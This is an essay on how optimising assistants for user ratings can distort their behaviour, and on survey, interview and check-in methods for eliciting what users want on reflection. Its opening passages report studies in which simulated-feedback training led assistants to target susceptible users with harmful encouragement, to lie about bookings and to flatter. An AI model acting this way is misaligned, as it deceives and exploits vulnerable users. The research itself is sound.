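They then set up most of the users with personal problems to reward sound advice, and a minority, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, to reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them. In a simplified version where users press thumbs-up whenever they get the kind of answer they reward, an assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, while one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100%.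 The incentive to target susceptible users is therefore only two percentage points, and a similar incentive was enough in training. The descriptions of susceptible users made them easy to spot, but the result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Safeguards helped only partly. Even when standard safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although they improved scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then talked more users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

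The study used only simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. It therefore shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small group of users, but not how many people have such a weakness. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

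Later work supports the general warning about training on thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chat models in a live product. The team found that a model predicting thumbs-up largely agreed with its main preference model but was too easy to exploit to be used directly as a reward. Users tended to skip the rating when the assistant asked a clarifying question and to press thumbs-up at the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. It also rewarded the flattery common at the end of conversations. After a failed experiment, the team used its predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. The predictor's faults resemble the goodbyes Meta AI learned from hearts, and are much milder than what Williams and colleagues saw.

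*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from any one simulation. In tests of leading models, rates of manipulation varied widely with the scenario and the instructions, and the models that manipulated most in one task didn't necessarily do so in another. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is unusual in real products. Neither paper shows real feedback leading an assistant to single out susceptible users, so the evidence for that 2024 result still comes from simulations.

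### Why waiting doesn't help

A developer could wait a few weeks before asking for a rating, which would deal with most changes of mood but not with the moral judgements that stayed changed for at least two weeks. Waiting could also make the rating more misleading if the user has come to believe something false. If the assistant tells the woman that her friend never cared and her accusing letter gets no reply, a year of silence will make her more certain of this, and she may stay as satisfied as the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

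Bob's case shows the same problem in numbers. The first conspiracy theory is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, while a round in which the system leaves him alone is worth 10. Adding up his ratings as he gives them:

| Rounds | Always show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A developer who measured only two rounds would leave Bob alone, while one who measured for longer would convert him. Regularly asking Bob what he wants and retraining the system on his answers doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that once converted, he will ask for more of the same.

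Waiting does help when the harm eventually lowers the ratings. For example, people click on sensational headlines, find the articles disappointing and stop trusting the site, so a longer test detects a loss of trust that a short one misses. The developer therefore has to know whether users will eventually notice the harm, and can't learn this from later ratings alone.

A comparison between users would be more informative. Suppose a developer randomly gives some users an assistant that recommends friendly notes and others one that urges them to settle everything first. If each group is equally sure a year later that its own assistant was right, their approval shows that both assistants are persuasive, but not which gave better advice. However, the developer would be deliberately giving some people advice that might end a friendship.

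### Standards for the assistant's role

If neither the user's earlier preferences nor her later ones are obviously the right standard, developers could judge assistants by something else. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose standards suited to each system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knew what the user wanted. When a choice was hard, it would give her the information she needed and let her decide. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, but might try to dissuade her from hurting someone in anger.

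Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar. Paid raters who compare answers for helpfulness or truthfulness mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, rather than report what they would want for themselves. Their ratings are then evidence about whether an assistant meets a standard, and that standard doesn't change when a user comes to approve of something else. The researchers would still let developers train systems on preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality.

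Under such standards, the assistant could suggest that the woman raise a grievance, but it couldn't invent facts about her friend or hide how the friend might react. A developer can check for lies and omissions without deciding whether her earlier or later views should prevail, which is an advantage over relying on her ratings. But the standards don't determine whether the assistant should suggest friendly notes or one honest complaint, and the developer must still distinguish letting her values develop from manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious where to draw that line.

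Somebody also has to choose the standards. Developers could do it, but they have a financial interest in users coming back. If raters vote, the majority may overlook harms that mainly affect a minority, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people most affected. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. If people can't agree, a developer could consider what they would agree to under fair conditions, or let them use different assistants where this harms nobody else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on rules to be easier than agreement on how to rank every possible outcome.

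That is plausible for a rule against lying, but less so for how firmly an assistant should encourage a widow to ring her sister, since reasonable people disagree about how much to interfere. If the parties don't actually negotiate, someone has to judge what they would have agreed to. At present, that would usually be the developer.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) emphasises that a society's values change over time, so any agreement would also need revising. If assistants shift many people's moral views even slightly, those people will bring the new views to the next negotiation. The influence would be easier to spot if some negotiators had used different assistants, or none.

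## Asking people what they want on reflection

Developers who doubt what ratings and clicks tell them can ask users what they want. Economists call the answers stated preferences, and these depend heavily on the question. A developer could ask at least five kinds of question about the student who wants a full solution to her statistics assignment late at night, although she took the course to learn:

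| Method | Example of a question | When | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about one item | Do you want more answers like this one? | Just after she reads it | What she favours now, and her guess about later |
| Question about her ideal self | Would you ideally want a full solution? | Before or after she reads it | A reflective preference |
| Standing instruction | How should the assistant treat your coursework from now on? | In advance, with nothing due | A reflective preference, and a prediction of her later one |
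| Structured interview | What do you pay attention to when you help someone learn? | In a quiet quarter of an hour | The values behind a reflective preference |
| Group deliberation | What should assistants do when students ask for solutions? | In a session with other people | Something closer to an informed preference, but the group's rather than hers |

To get a hindsight judgement from any of these, the developer has to wait until after the exam and ask again. The answers may be evidence about welfare, but they don't measure it.

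### What film renters planned and what they watched

Someone who writes a standing instruction is choosing for a later self, who may not follow it. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied such choices using 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, over four months in 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, listed the films they wanted in order of preference, and kept up to three at home for as long as they liked. They therefore ranked films for some future evening but decided which one to watch on the night itself.

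The researchers had 145 people score films as "should" films, which mainly offer long-term value, and as "want" films, which mainly offer immediate pleasure. They subtracted one score from the other and used genre, age and other features to estimate the difference for every film in the company's library. The most extreme "should" film was a wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*. They estimated that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half, or 17%, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

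Customers also sent films back in a different order from the one they had chosen. They returned a pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the film they had ranked higher was the more worthy of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy. The gap is real but small, and most reversals evidently had other causes. The true effect may be larger, since some customers never had both films at home together and so couldn't have swapped them. Only 55% of customers with enough rentals to analyse kept worthy films longer at all.

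The gap narrowed with experience. A film one standard deviation further towards "should" stayed about 2.1% longer with a customer of average experience, and about 1.3% longer with one who had rented a standard deviation more films. Customers went on renting documentaries as much as before, but what they watched came closer to what they had listed, which suggests that they meant what they put on their lists. This weakens a reply that a defender of revealed preference could make, that people listed documentaries to feel cultured and showed their real taste in the evening.

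Some of the delay may have been sensible. When Milkman and colleagues asked 121 other renters why they had watched films out of order, 31% said they were saving the serious one until they were in the mood, while 64.5% said the other film appealed to them more at the time.

### Asking Twitter users about single posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared users' behaviour with their survey answers. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or engage in some other way. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Each user then went through these posts in random order and said whether they wanted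 to see posts like each one on Twitter.

Users liked the posts ranked by engagement slightly better overall than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by engagement. The political posts ranked by engagement were also much angrier than the recent ones, and the engagement-ranked posts as a whole left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

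The researchers then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the one ranked by engagement.

The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. People still favoured their own side when a survey made them stop and consider each post, so they apparently don't do it only on impulse.

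One remedy is to break ties in a user's ratings by choosing the less hostile posts. If she says yes to eight posts and is indifferent to seven, a ten-post timeline has room for two of the seven, and a developer can pick the least hostile two without overriding anything she said. In the researchers' simulation, a rule of this kind greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more posts from their own side.

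Nobody used the third timeline, and about half of the posts available for it were ones Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A similar survey of an assistant's users would probably identify answers that people read on impulse but don't value. It would be less effective at identifying flattery. If the assistant drafts an accusing letter to a woman's friend and she likes it because she thinks it is fair, she would say she wants more drafts like it.

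### Recommending what people would ideally read

People judge their own wants when they say what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), 898 people answered two questions about each of 52 news articles: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The researchers trained models to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles.

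They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally want to read, and the rest got a random one. The two predictions were often the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance.

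| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. A company that targeted users' ideals would get fewer clicks and its users would enjoy themselves somewhat less, but they would think better of the company and might pay more.

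The lower click rate matters more than it seems, because the researchers had everyone read the recommended article, including people who had turned it down. On a real site those people would have skipped it. If we count 1 on the scale as no benefit and assume that a skipped article does nothing, the ideal recommendation yields 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of feeling better off per person and the actual one yields 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14, so the advantage almost disappears. This calculation is rough, because people who choose an article may get more out of it than people who have to read it.

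People also reported the benefits themselves, minutes after reading. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably also think she ought to feel better off afterwards. Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether anybody saved more money or came back to the service.

### Instructions written in advance

A standing instruction lets the user decide when to reflect. On a quiet Sunday, the student can tell the assistant to give her only hints with coursework. Ziems and colleagues point out that most users have little influence over how assistants work, but that features such as personal memory let them adjust an assistant to some extent. Khambatta and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, where users could ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever they usually click on.

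She may change her mind at eleven at night. If the assistant always follows her latest request, the instruction fails when she needs it. If the assistant refuses, it may misjudge her, since she may have already solved the problem and want to check her work. It could instead remind her of the instruction and ask whether she wants to set it aside tonight, which takes her a few seconds and leaves the decision to her.

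People who write instructions when they are calm also tend to underestimate how strongly they will feel later, like the smokers who predicted their cravings between cigarettes. An instruction is therefore good evidence of what someone endorses, but weaker evidence of what she can stick to. It also covers only the situations she thought of. The man who sent a ready-made breakup message probably wouldn't have written a rule about breakup messages beforehand.

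### Interviews and the moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method meant to identify what people care about beyond the slogans they use. They tried it on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three difficult requests to an assistant and discussed with a chatbot, built on GPT-4, what the assistant should consider in its reply. The median participant took 15 minutes.

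One request came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what to do. A participant might begin with "Abortion is murder". The chatbot would then ask about a time when he, or somebody he admires, had helped a person with a hard choice, and what he paid attention to. He might answer that he looked for older people who could give the person perspective. A participant who began with "pro-choice" might answer that she tried not to impose any agenda. An assistant could follow both answers, even though the slogans contradict each other. The chatbot turned each answer into a short "values card", which the participant could edit.

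GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one card's value to another's. Participants read three of them and voted on whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define "wiser" to mean that the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. Where most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

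They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If ten people vote that B is wiser than A and only three vote that C is wiser than B, B ranks first in a simple count, but C ranks first under PageRank because it inherits B's support. The researchers checked whether this raises the ranking of values described by people with relevant experience. Women who had considered an abortion most often described a value called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count.

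Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89%, including people whose value hadn't won, thought their value had a fair place in the graph. But most of them were describing how to advise someone else. The graph could show an assistant what many Americans consider wise advice for the girl, while her own preference might differ from all 85 values.

GPT-4's role is a more serious problem. It conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and wrote stories designed to make each change from one value to another look like growth. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway a vote. They could test this by also writing a story for the reverse of each change and seeing whether people still preferred the same value.

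Even an interviewer that only asks questions can influence the answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements. It was instructed to act as a neutral, empathetic ethics coach and to push people in one direction with questions and comparisons, without judging them or revealing its aim. If a participant feels that a card expresses what she cares about, that is therefore only weak evidence that she cared about it before the interview.

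In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger moral graph and didn't yet know whether users would like it. Their later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), proposes using "thick models of value" to align AI and institutions together. As *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) summarises the idea, a model can behave as intended and still cause harm if the company running it has an exploitative business model. That applies to every method here, because a developer can interview users about their values and still be paid according to how long they stay.

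### Deciding in a group

When users deliberate together, they can learn facts they didn't have on their own. A widow who talks to an assistant every night might learn from other widows that their sisters were glad to visit. How much people learn depends on whether they hear one another's reasons.

For Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Anthropic took part in, members of the public used a website called Polis to propose rules for an assistant and vote on each other's proposals. Polis favours statements that appeal to otherwise different groups of voters. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that this rewards vagueness. People supported statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which wouldn't help a developer decide what to do about a student with a deadline.

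The researchers ran two Polis votes for comparison, and participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher on every relevant question. Moral Graph Elicitation was the researchers' own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. About 70% of those who used it felt they had learned something about other people's values, although they had only read cards and stories and had never spoken to one another.

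Groups are better suited to setting rules for everyone than to discovering what one person wants. A panel could decide that assistants should offer hints before solutions, but that wouldn't reveal why a particular student is taking the course.

### Answers that depend on the question

All these methods assume that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. The gambling studies by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this. They used pairs of bets like these:

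- **Safe bet:** a 90% chance of £10.
- **Long shot:** a 20% chance of £45.

A safe bet and a long shot can each be worth £9 on average. Many people choose the safe bet when they have to pick one. But if they own the bets and must name their lowest selling price for each, many ask more for the long shot, perhaps £12 compared with £8.50 for the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people who choose look mainly at the chance of winning, while people who set a price start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing.

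Somebody who acted on all these answers would lose money. She would pay £12 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet because she prefers that, and sell the safe bet for £8.50, leaving her with no bet and £3.50 less than she started with. Neither her prices nor her choice obviously shows her real preference, and she may have worked out both only when asked.

Khambatta and colleagues' results look similar. The service that targeted actual preferences did better when judged by which article people chose, but people would pay more for the service that targeted ideals. The comparison isn't exact, because different people used each service and they priced the whole service rather than one article. Still, a developer could conclude that either service was better, depending on which question they asked.

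Some preferences stay the same however the question is worded. Hardly anyone, for example, would choose a 90% chance of £5 over a 90% chance of £10. Wording affects answers most when the options are close, or when each is better in a different way, as when one letter is honest and another is kind. A developer can ask the same question in several ways and rely only on the answers that don't change.

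People also tend to give respectable answers when asked about their ideals, and the news study has a hint of this. Recommending an article chosen for each person, instead of the same popular one to everybody, improved the match with what people actually wanted by 6.6 points out of 100, but the match with their ideals by only 3.2. Ideals may just be harder to predict, but people may also share an idea of what a sensible person reads and report it as their own ideal. A user who switches on a "hints only" setting gives better evidence than one who ticks a box to say she values learning, because the setting limits the help she gets.

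Reflection takes effort. Milli and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, and they couldn't rule out that answering questions about twenty posts had tired the rest. A 15-minute interview about each of thirty kinds of request would take seven and a half hours, and people who agreed to this would probably be unusually patient or introspective.

### When answers and behaviour disagree

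When what people say they want conflicts with what they do, which to believe depends on the cause of the conflict. If the student means to use hints but gives in when she is tired, her stated preference is the better guide, but if she says she wants hints only because it sounds studious, her behaviour is the better guide.

Experience can help separate these causes, as it did with the film renters. If long-time users of a service start acting on their plans, the plans were probably sincere. If they drop the plans and seem content, the plans may have been for show, or the users may have given up. A developer would need to ask them which.

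Developers could avoid surveys by observing behaviour for longer. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that this would move algorithms from what people want towards what they think they should do. It also suggests training on the choices of people who are already in a desirable state, such as safer drivers or happier users. That seems reasonable for driving but could go badly for emotional support, because what suits a happy person with many friends may not suit a lonely widow.

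A small survey can also help a developer interpret a large amount of behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe earlier work that counts engagement only to the extent that it matches, and helps predict, what users say they value. Suppose a developer asks users whether a thousand long conversations were worth the time, and they say yes for 80% of those about code and 35% of those about quarrels with relatives (the numbers are invented). The developer can then treat length as a good sign for code and a warning for quarrels, and apply this to millions of conversations without asking anyone else. But if flattery or a wish to sound respectable skewed the survey answers, it would also skew how the developer interpreted the millions of conversations, and the developer would have to repeat the survey as the assistant and its users changed.

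A user's stated preference and her later choices can each help correct a misreading of the other. Suppose a student has asked an AI assistant to give her only hints. If she overrides this instruction on two of twenty assignments, she probably had a deadline, and the assistant should keep following it. If she overrides it on eighteen, the assistant should ask her at a calm moment whether she still wants it.

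## Designing feedback for people who rely on an assistant for emotional support

A developer can ask a student about her hints-only setting at any time, and even a clumsy question does no harm, but it is harder to ask a widow about the assistant she talks to for an hour every night. When she is distressed, she may judge a conversation by whether it made the last ten minutes easier and give little thought to next month. But feeling less lonely for an evening is a benefit in itself, even if nothing else in her life has changed.

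The widow may also have a reason to hide how much she depends on the assistant. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its daily users learned that a company can take away an assistant they are attached to. She may expect that if she admits she can't get through an evening without hers, the developer will make it colder or limit her hours. Asking for feedback can also hurt her. A request for a star rating just after she has described her husband's death reminds her that she is using a product, and may stop her from continuing.

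### What to ask, and when

A thumbs-up mixes two judgements that a developer could ask about separately: "Did you feel heard?" and "Did this help?" A widow, for example, can say whether she felt heard as soon as the conversation ends, but to say whether it helped, she has to guess how she will sleep and whether she will feel better tomorrow.

Asking a grieving user only whether a conversation helped would undervalue listening. Nobody can fix a death, and an assistant that learned to earn high ratings for helping might start giving tips instead of listening. But if the only question were whether she felt heard, her ratings would reward agreement, because she may feel heard when the assistant tells her that her sister has been selfish.

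The wording of a rating question can change which reply ranks first. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit and had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compare replies without knowing who wrote them. Replies by language models ranked above the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when raters considered long-term benefit. In a second study, a model revised both human and AI replies. The revised human replies ranked first overall, but the revised GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The raters were guessing about a stranger's future, and the researchers had left out posts about acute crises. The study is therefore a good reason to ask about long-term benefit separately from overall preference, but it is weak evidence that raters judge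 long-term benefit correctly.

Two questions also take more work to answer, and a grateful user may give both the same score. A developer could test whether this happens with a few hundred volunteers, and drop one question from the nightly version if the two scores nearly always match.

Feedback questions are harder to time for grief than for travel or shopping. BITE could wait for a related email before asking again, but no email would show that someone has become less lonely. A developer could ask after unusually long conversations, but would then hear mostly about the worst nights. Choosing nights at random avoids this. A midday question a week or two later gives the widow time to notice effects, although at midday she may underestimate how bad the nights are. If her nighttime and midday answers differ, averaging them would hide the difference, which is what the developer most needs to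 know.

If a user seems to be in danger, any question about the product should wait. Even a well-meant interruption can produce misleading feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder asks whether this is a good time to stop and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the button for stopping also praises the chat. OpenAI doesn't say whether it records these presses as feedback, but a developer who did would count users who stopped because they were tired as satisfied.

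### Whose ratings should train the model

People who depend on an assistant can supply far more than their share of its ratings. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If each of these users rated a conversation every night and everyone else rated one every twenty weeks, the attached users would provide 17% of all ratings. If the developer counted at most one rating per person per week, their share would fall to 3%.

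Former users are worth asking too, because they know how life went without the assistant and no longer fear losing it. A widow's sister could say whether the two see each other less, but the widow may not want her sister to know about her conversations with the assistant. A developer should therefore ask relatives only if the user suggests it.

The hardest ratings to decide whether to use in training are those given in a crisis. If they are left out, an assistant's treatment of people in crisis will be shaped by the ratings of people who are not. Someone desperate may give a thumbs-down because the assistant lectured her or repeated a helpline number she had already tried. A thumbs-up is harder to use because she may be rewarding whatever soothed her fastest. A sensible compromise is to have trained staff read conversations that got a thumbs-down, with users' consent, and to keep a thumbs-up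 out of training unless a later check-in supports it.

To apply such a rule, the developer has to recognise when a user is in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that a system that catches a useful share of these rare cases will also flag harmless conversations. If a classifier catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then out of 10,000 users it flags about 14 of the 15 in crisis and about 100 who are not. Only about 12% of the flagged users are in crisis.

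That is good enough for deciding whose ratings to leave out of training, because the developer loses the ratings of only about 1% of users. It is a poor basis for restricting what people can talk about, because seven out of eight of those affected would not be in crisis.

### Return visits

In its post on what it optimises for, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both can be true for someone with a tax question, who gets her answer in five minutes and comes back next year.

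A widow who relies on an assistant for emotional support will probably need fewer conversations if they help her return to her old life, but she may need more if they take the place of her friends. In a month-long trial of warm and cold assistants, some people came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A developer who rewarded return visits would count these people as successes.

Ignoring return visits altogether also has a drawback. An assistant that sent every grieving person to a therapist after two sentences would drive many of them away, and nightly ratings might not show this because those people would have stopped giving ratings. A developer can avoid both mistakes by never rewarding return visits in emotional conversations, but treating a sharp rise or fall in visits as a reason to ask how the person is.

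### What clinicians can judge

Clinicians have watched people become dependent over months, and they are less likely than users to be swayed when an assistant praises the user. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. In 507 responses to users who showed signs of emotional reliance, the clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

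The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair. How good this is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician approved half of all responses at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), only slightly less than 71%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share they approved.

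Members of the same network of clinicians also wrote model answers and advised OpenAI on its approach. The network's ratings therefore partly measure whether GPT-5 had learned what clinicians recommended. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether users were better off.

A clinician who reads a transcript can't see whether the widow rang her sister on Tuesday. Professional habit may also lead clinicians to favour referrals. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, gives a reason not to turn that habit into a rule. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this didn't serve the person, it might generalise this into caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

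Users may not want what advisers would choose for them. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates, and many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one than with a structured coach. Their answers varied with their well-being and their trust in AI. Clinicians are probably most useful for spotting replies that could do harm, such as encouragement to drop a friend, and have much less basis for deciding how much time with an assistant is too much for a particular user.

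### A scheme for one widow

Here is how these choices might fit together for the widow. The details are invented, and nobody has tested the scheme.

| Part | What she sees | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate question | On two random nights a week, after she has said goodnight: "Did you feel heard?" (1 to 5, or skip) | Finding conversations that went badly |
| Later check-in | Every second Sunday at midday: "Have these conversations helped?" (1 to 5) | The main evidence for training |
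| Her own goal | A form she fills in during the first fortnight and can change whenever she likes | A standard that she has chosen |
| Signs of isolation | At each check-in: "On how many of the last seven days did you spend time with someone you know?" | A comparison with her own earlier answers |

She sets the goal on a plain form because an assistant that interviewed her could influence what she wrote. She does it early, before months of conversation have had a chance to change her standards. Suppose she writes that she wants to go back to her choir. These are her answers:

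| | Week 2 | Week 6 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard (average) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Conversations helped | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Been to choir | No | Once | No |
| Days with someone she knows | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A developer who looked only at the nightly ratings would conclude that the assistant suits her better over time, and would train it to do more of the same. The check-in rating is consistent with that conclusion. The only signs that something may be wrong are the choir and the days with other people.

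The developer needs a rule for such disagreements, and should fix it before seeing any results. This one has four parts:

1. If she appears to be in danger, the assistant follows its crisis procedure, whatever her ratings are.
2. If the check-in disagrees with the nightly ratings, the developer goes by the check-in, because she has had time to notice the effects.
3. If both are favourable but her contact with people has fallen at two check-ins in a row, the developer stops using her favourable ratings as a reward, and the assistant tells her once what her answers show.
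4. She decides what happens next. She can keep her goal, change it or drop it, and the conversations continue either way.

By week 10 the third part applies. The assistant might mention that the widow had wanted to go back to choir and has been seeing fewer people, and ask whether that still matters to her. If she replies that she doesn't want to burden her sister, it could ask whether her sister has ever said she was a burden. That might correct the mistaken belief that keeps her at home.

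The rule will sometimes be wrong. The widow's sister may have been on holiday, or the widow may have had flu. The scheme also can't show that the assistant caused her isolation, because many people withdraw after a death and she might have withdrawn further without the assistant. To find that out, a developer would have to give consenting users different versions at random and compare what happens to them. But the scheme can stop the developer from treating her ratings as proof of success while her contact with other people is shrinking.

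The rule deliberately doesn't let developers ignore poor ratings when a user's contact with other people rises, even though a fall in contact is enough to keep favourable ratings out of training. If the widow sees more people but says her conversations with the assistant upset her, the developer should still find out why.

### Who answers the check-in

Missing answers could undermine the scheme, especially when a developer uses it to compare two versions of an assistant. Suppose 1,000 bereaved people use a version that encourages them to see friends, and 1,000 use a version that encourages them to keep talking to it. The check-in appears inside the app after three months, but many of those who have recovered no longer open the app, so they don't answer.

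| | Encourages seeing friends | Encourages more talking |
|---|---|---|
| Better off | 700 | 500 |
| Better off and answered | 100 | 400 |
| Not better off and answered | 150 | 300 |
| Share better off among those who answered | 40% | 57% |

The version that encourages seeing friends helped 200 more people but looks worse by 17 percentage points, because the people it helped have stopped using the assistant and no longer see the question. A developer who trained on these answers would reward the version that keeps people talking to the assistant. Emailing the question would reach some of those who had left, but people who are doing badly may not open the email, which could make the results look too good.

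From the answers alone, the developer could say only that the first version helped between 10% and 85% of its users and the second between 40% and 70%. Those ranges overlap, so the developer can't tell which version helped more people. But suppose the developer had asked at the start for permission to phone people later, and now reaches a random 100 of those who didn't answer in each group. About 80 in the first group and 33 in the second are better off. Applying these shares to everyone who didn't answer gives 100 + 0.80 × 750 = 700 people helped by the first version and 400 + 0.33 × 300 = 499 by the second, both very close to the true numbers.

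Some people won't answer the phone either. Even with paid participants, Gebreegziabher and colleagues got second ratings for fewer than half of their conversations. A developer would still learn more from a few hundred persistent calls than from a hundred thousand answers from people who happened to open the app.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for, and what they have measured

OpenAI's August 2025 post mostly describes aims. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through instead of deciding for her. OpenAI also says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, as it promised after the GPT-4o update, but the post contains no such measurements.

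OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations contains results. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad responses to users who seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It used the descriptions to train the model and to track its behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores on the automated test.

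| How OpenAI measured responses about emotional reliance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer responses that fell short |
| Automated test on hard cases | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Score up from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |

On the automated test, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of 95%. The clinicians used a different comparison model, so their smaller figure isn't evidence that the test was wrong. But language models graded the test by OpenAI's own policies, and a model trained on those policies would be likely to do well. OpenAI also built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the initial failure rate of 49.3% doesn't mean that about half of ordinary responses were poor. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 was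 meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy reliance.

These figures measure what ChatGPT writes, not whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends. In OpenAI's example of a good response, a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give him, and that he deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question might help him understand himself, but it also invites him to keep chatting. Only a later measurement of his life outside the app could show which effect was stronger.

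OpenAI's later publications expand the safeguards more than they add evidence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way of carrying warnings from one conversation to the next, but only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI's models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The company reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18, but these tests, too, measure responses to difficult cases.

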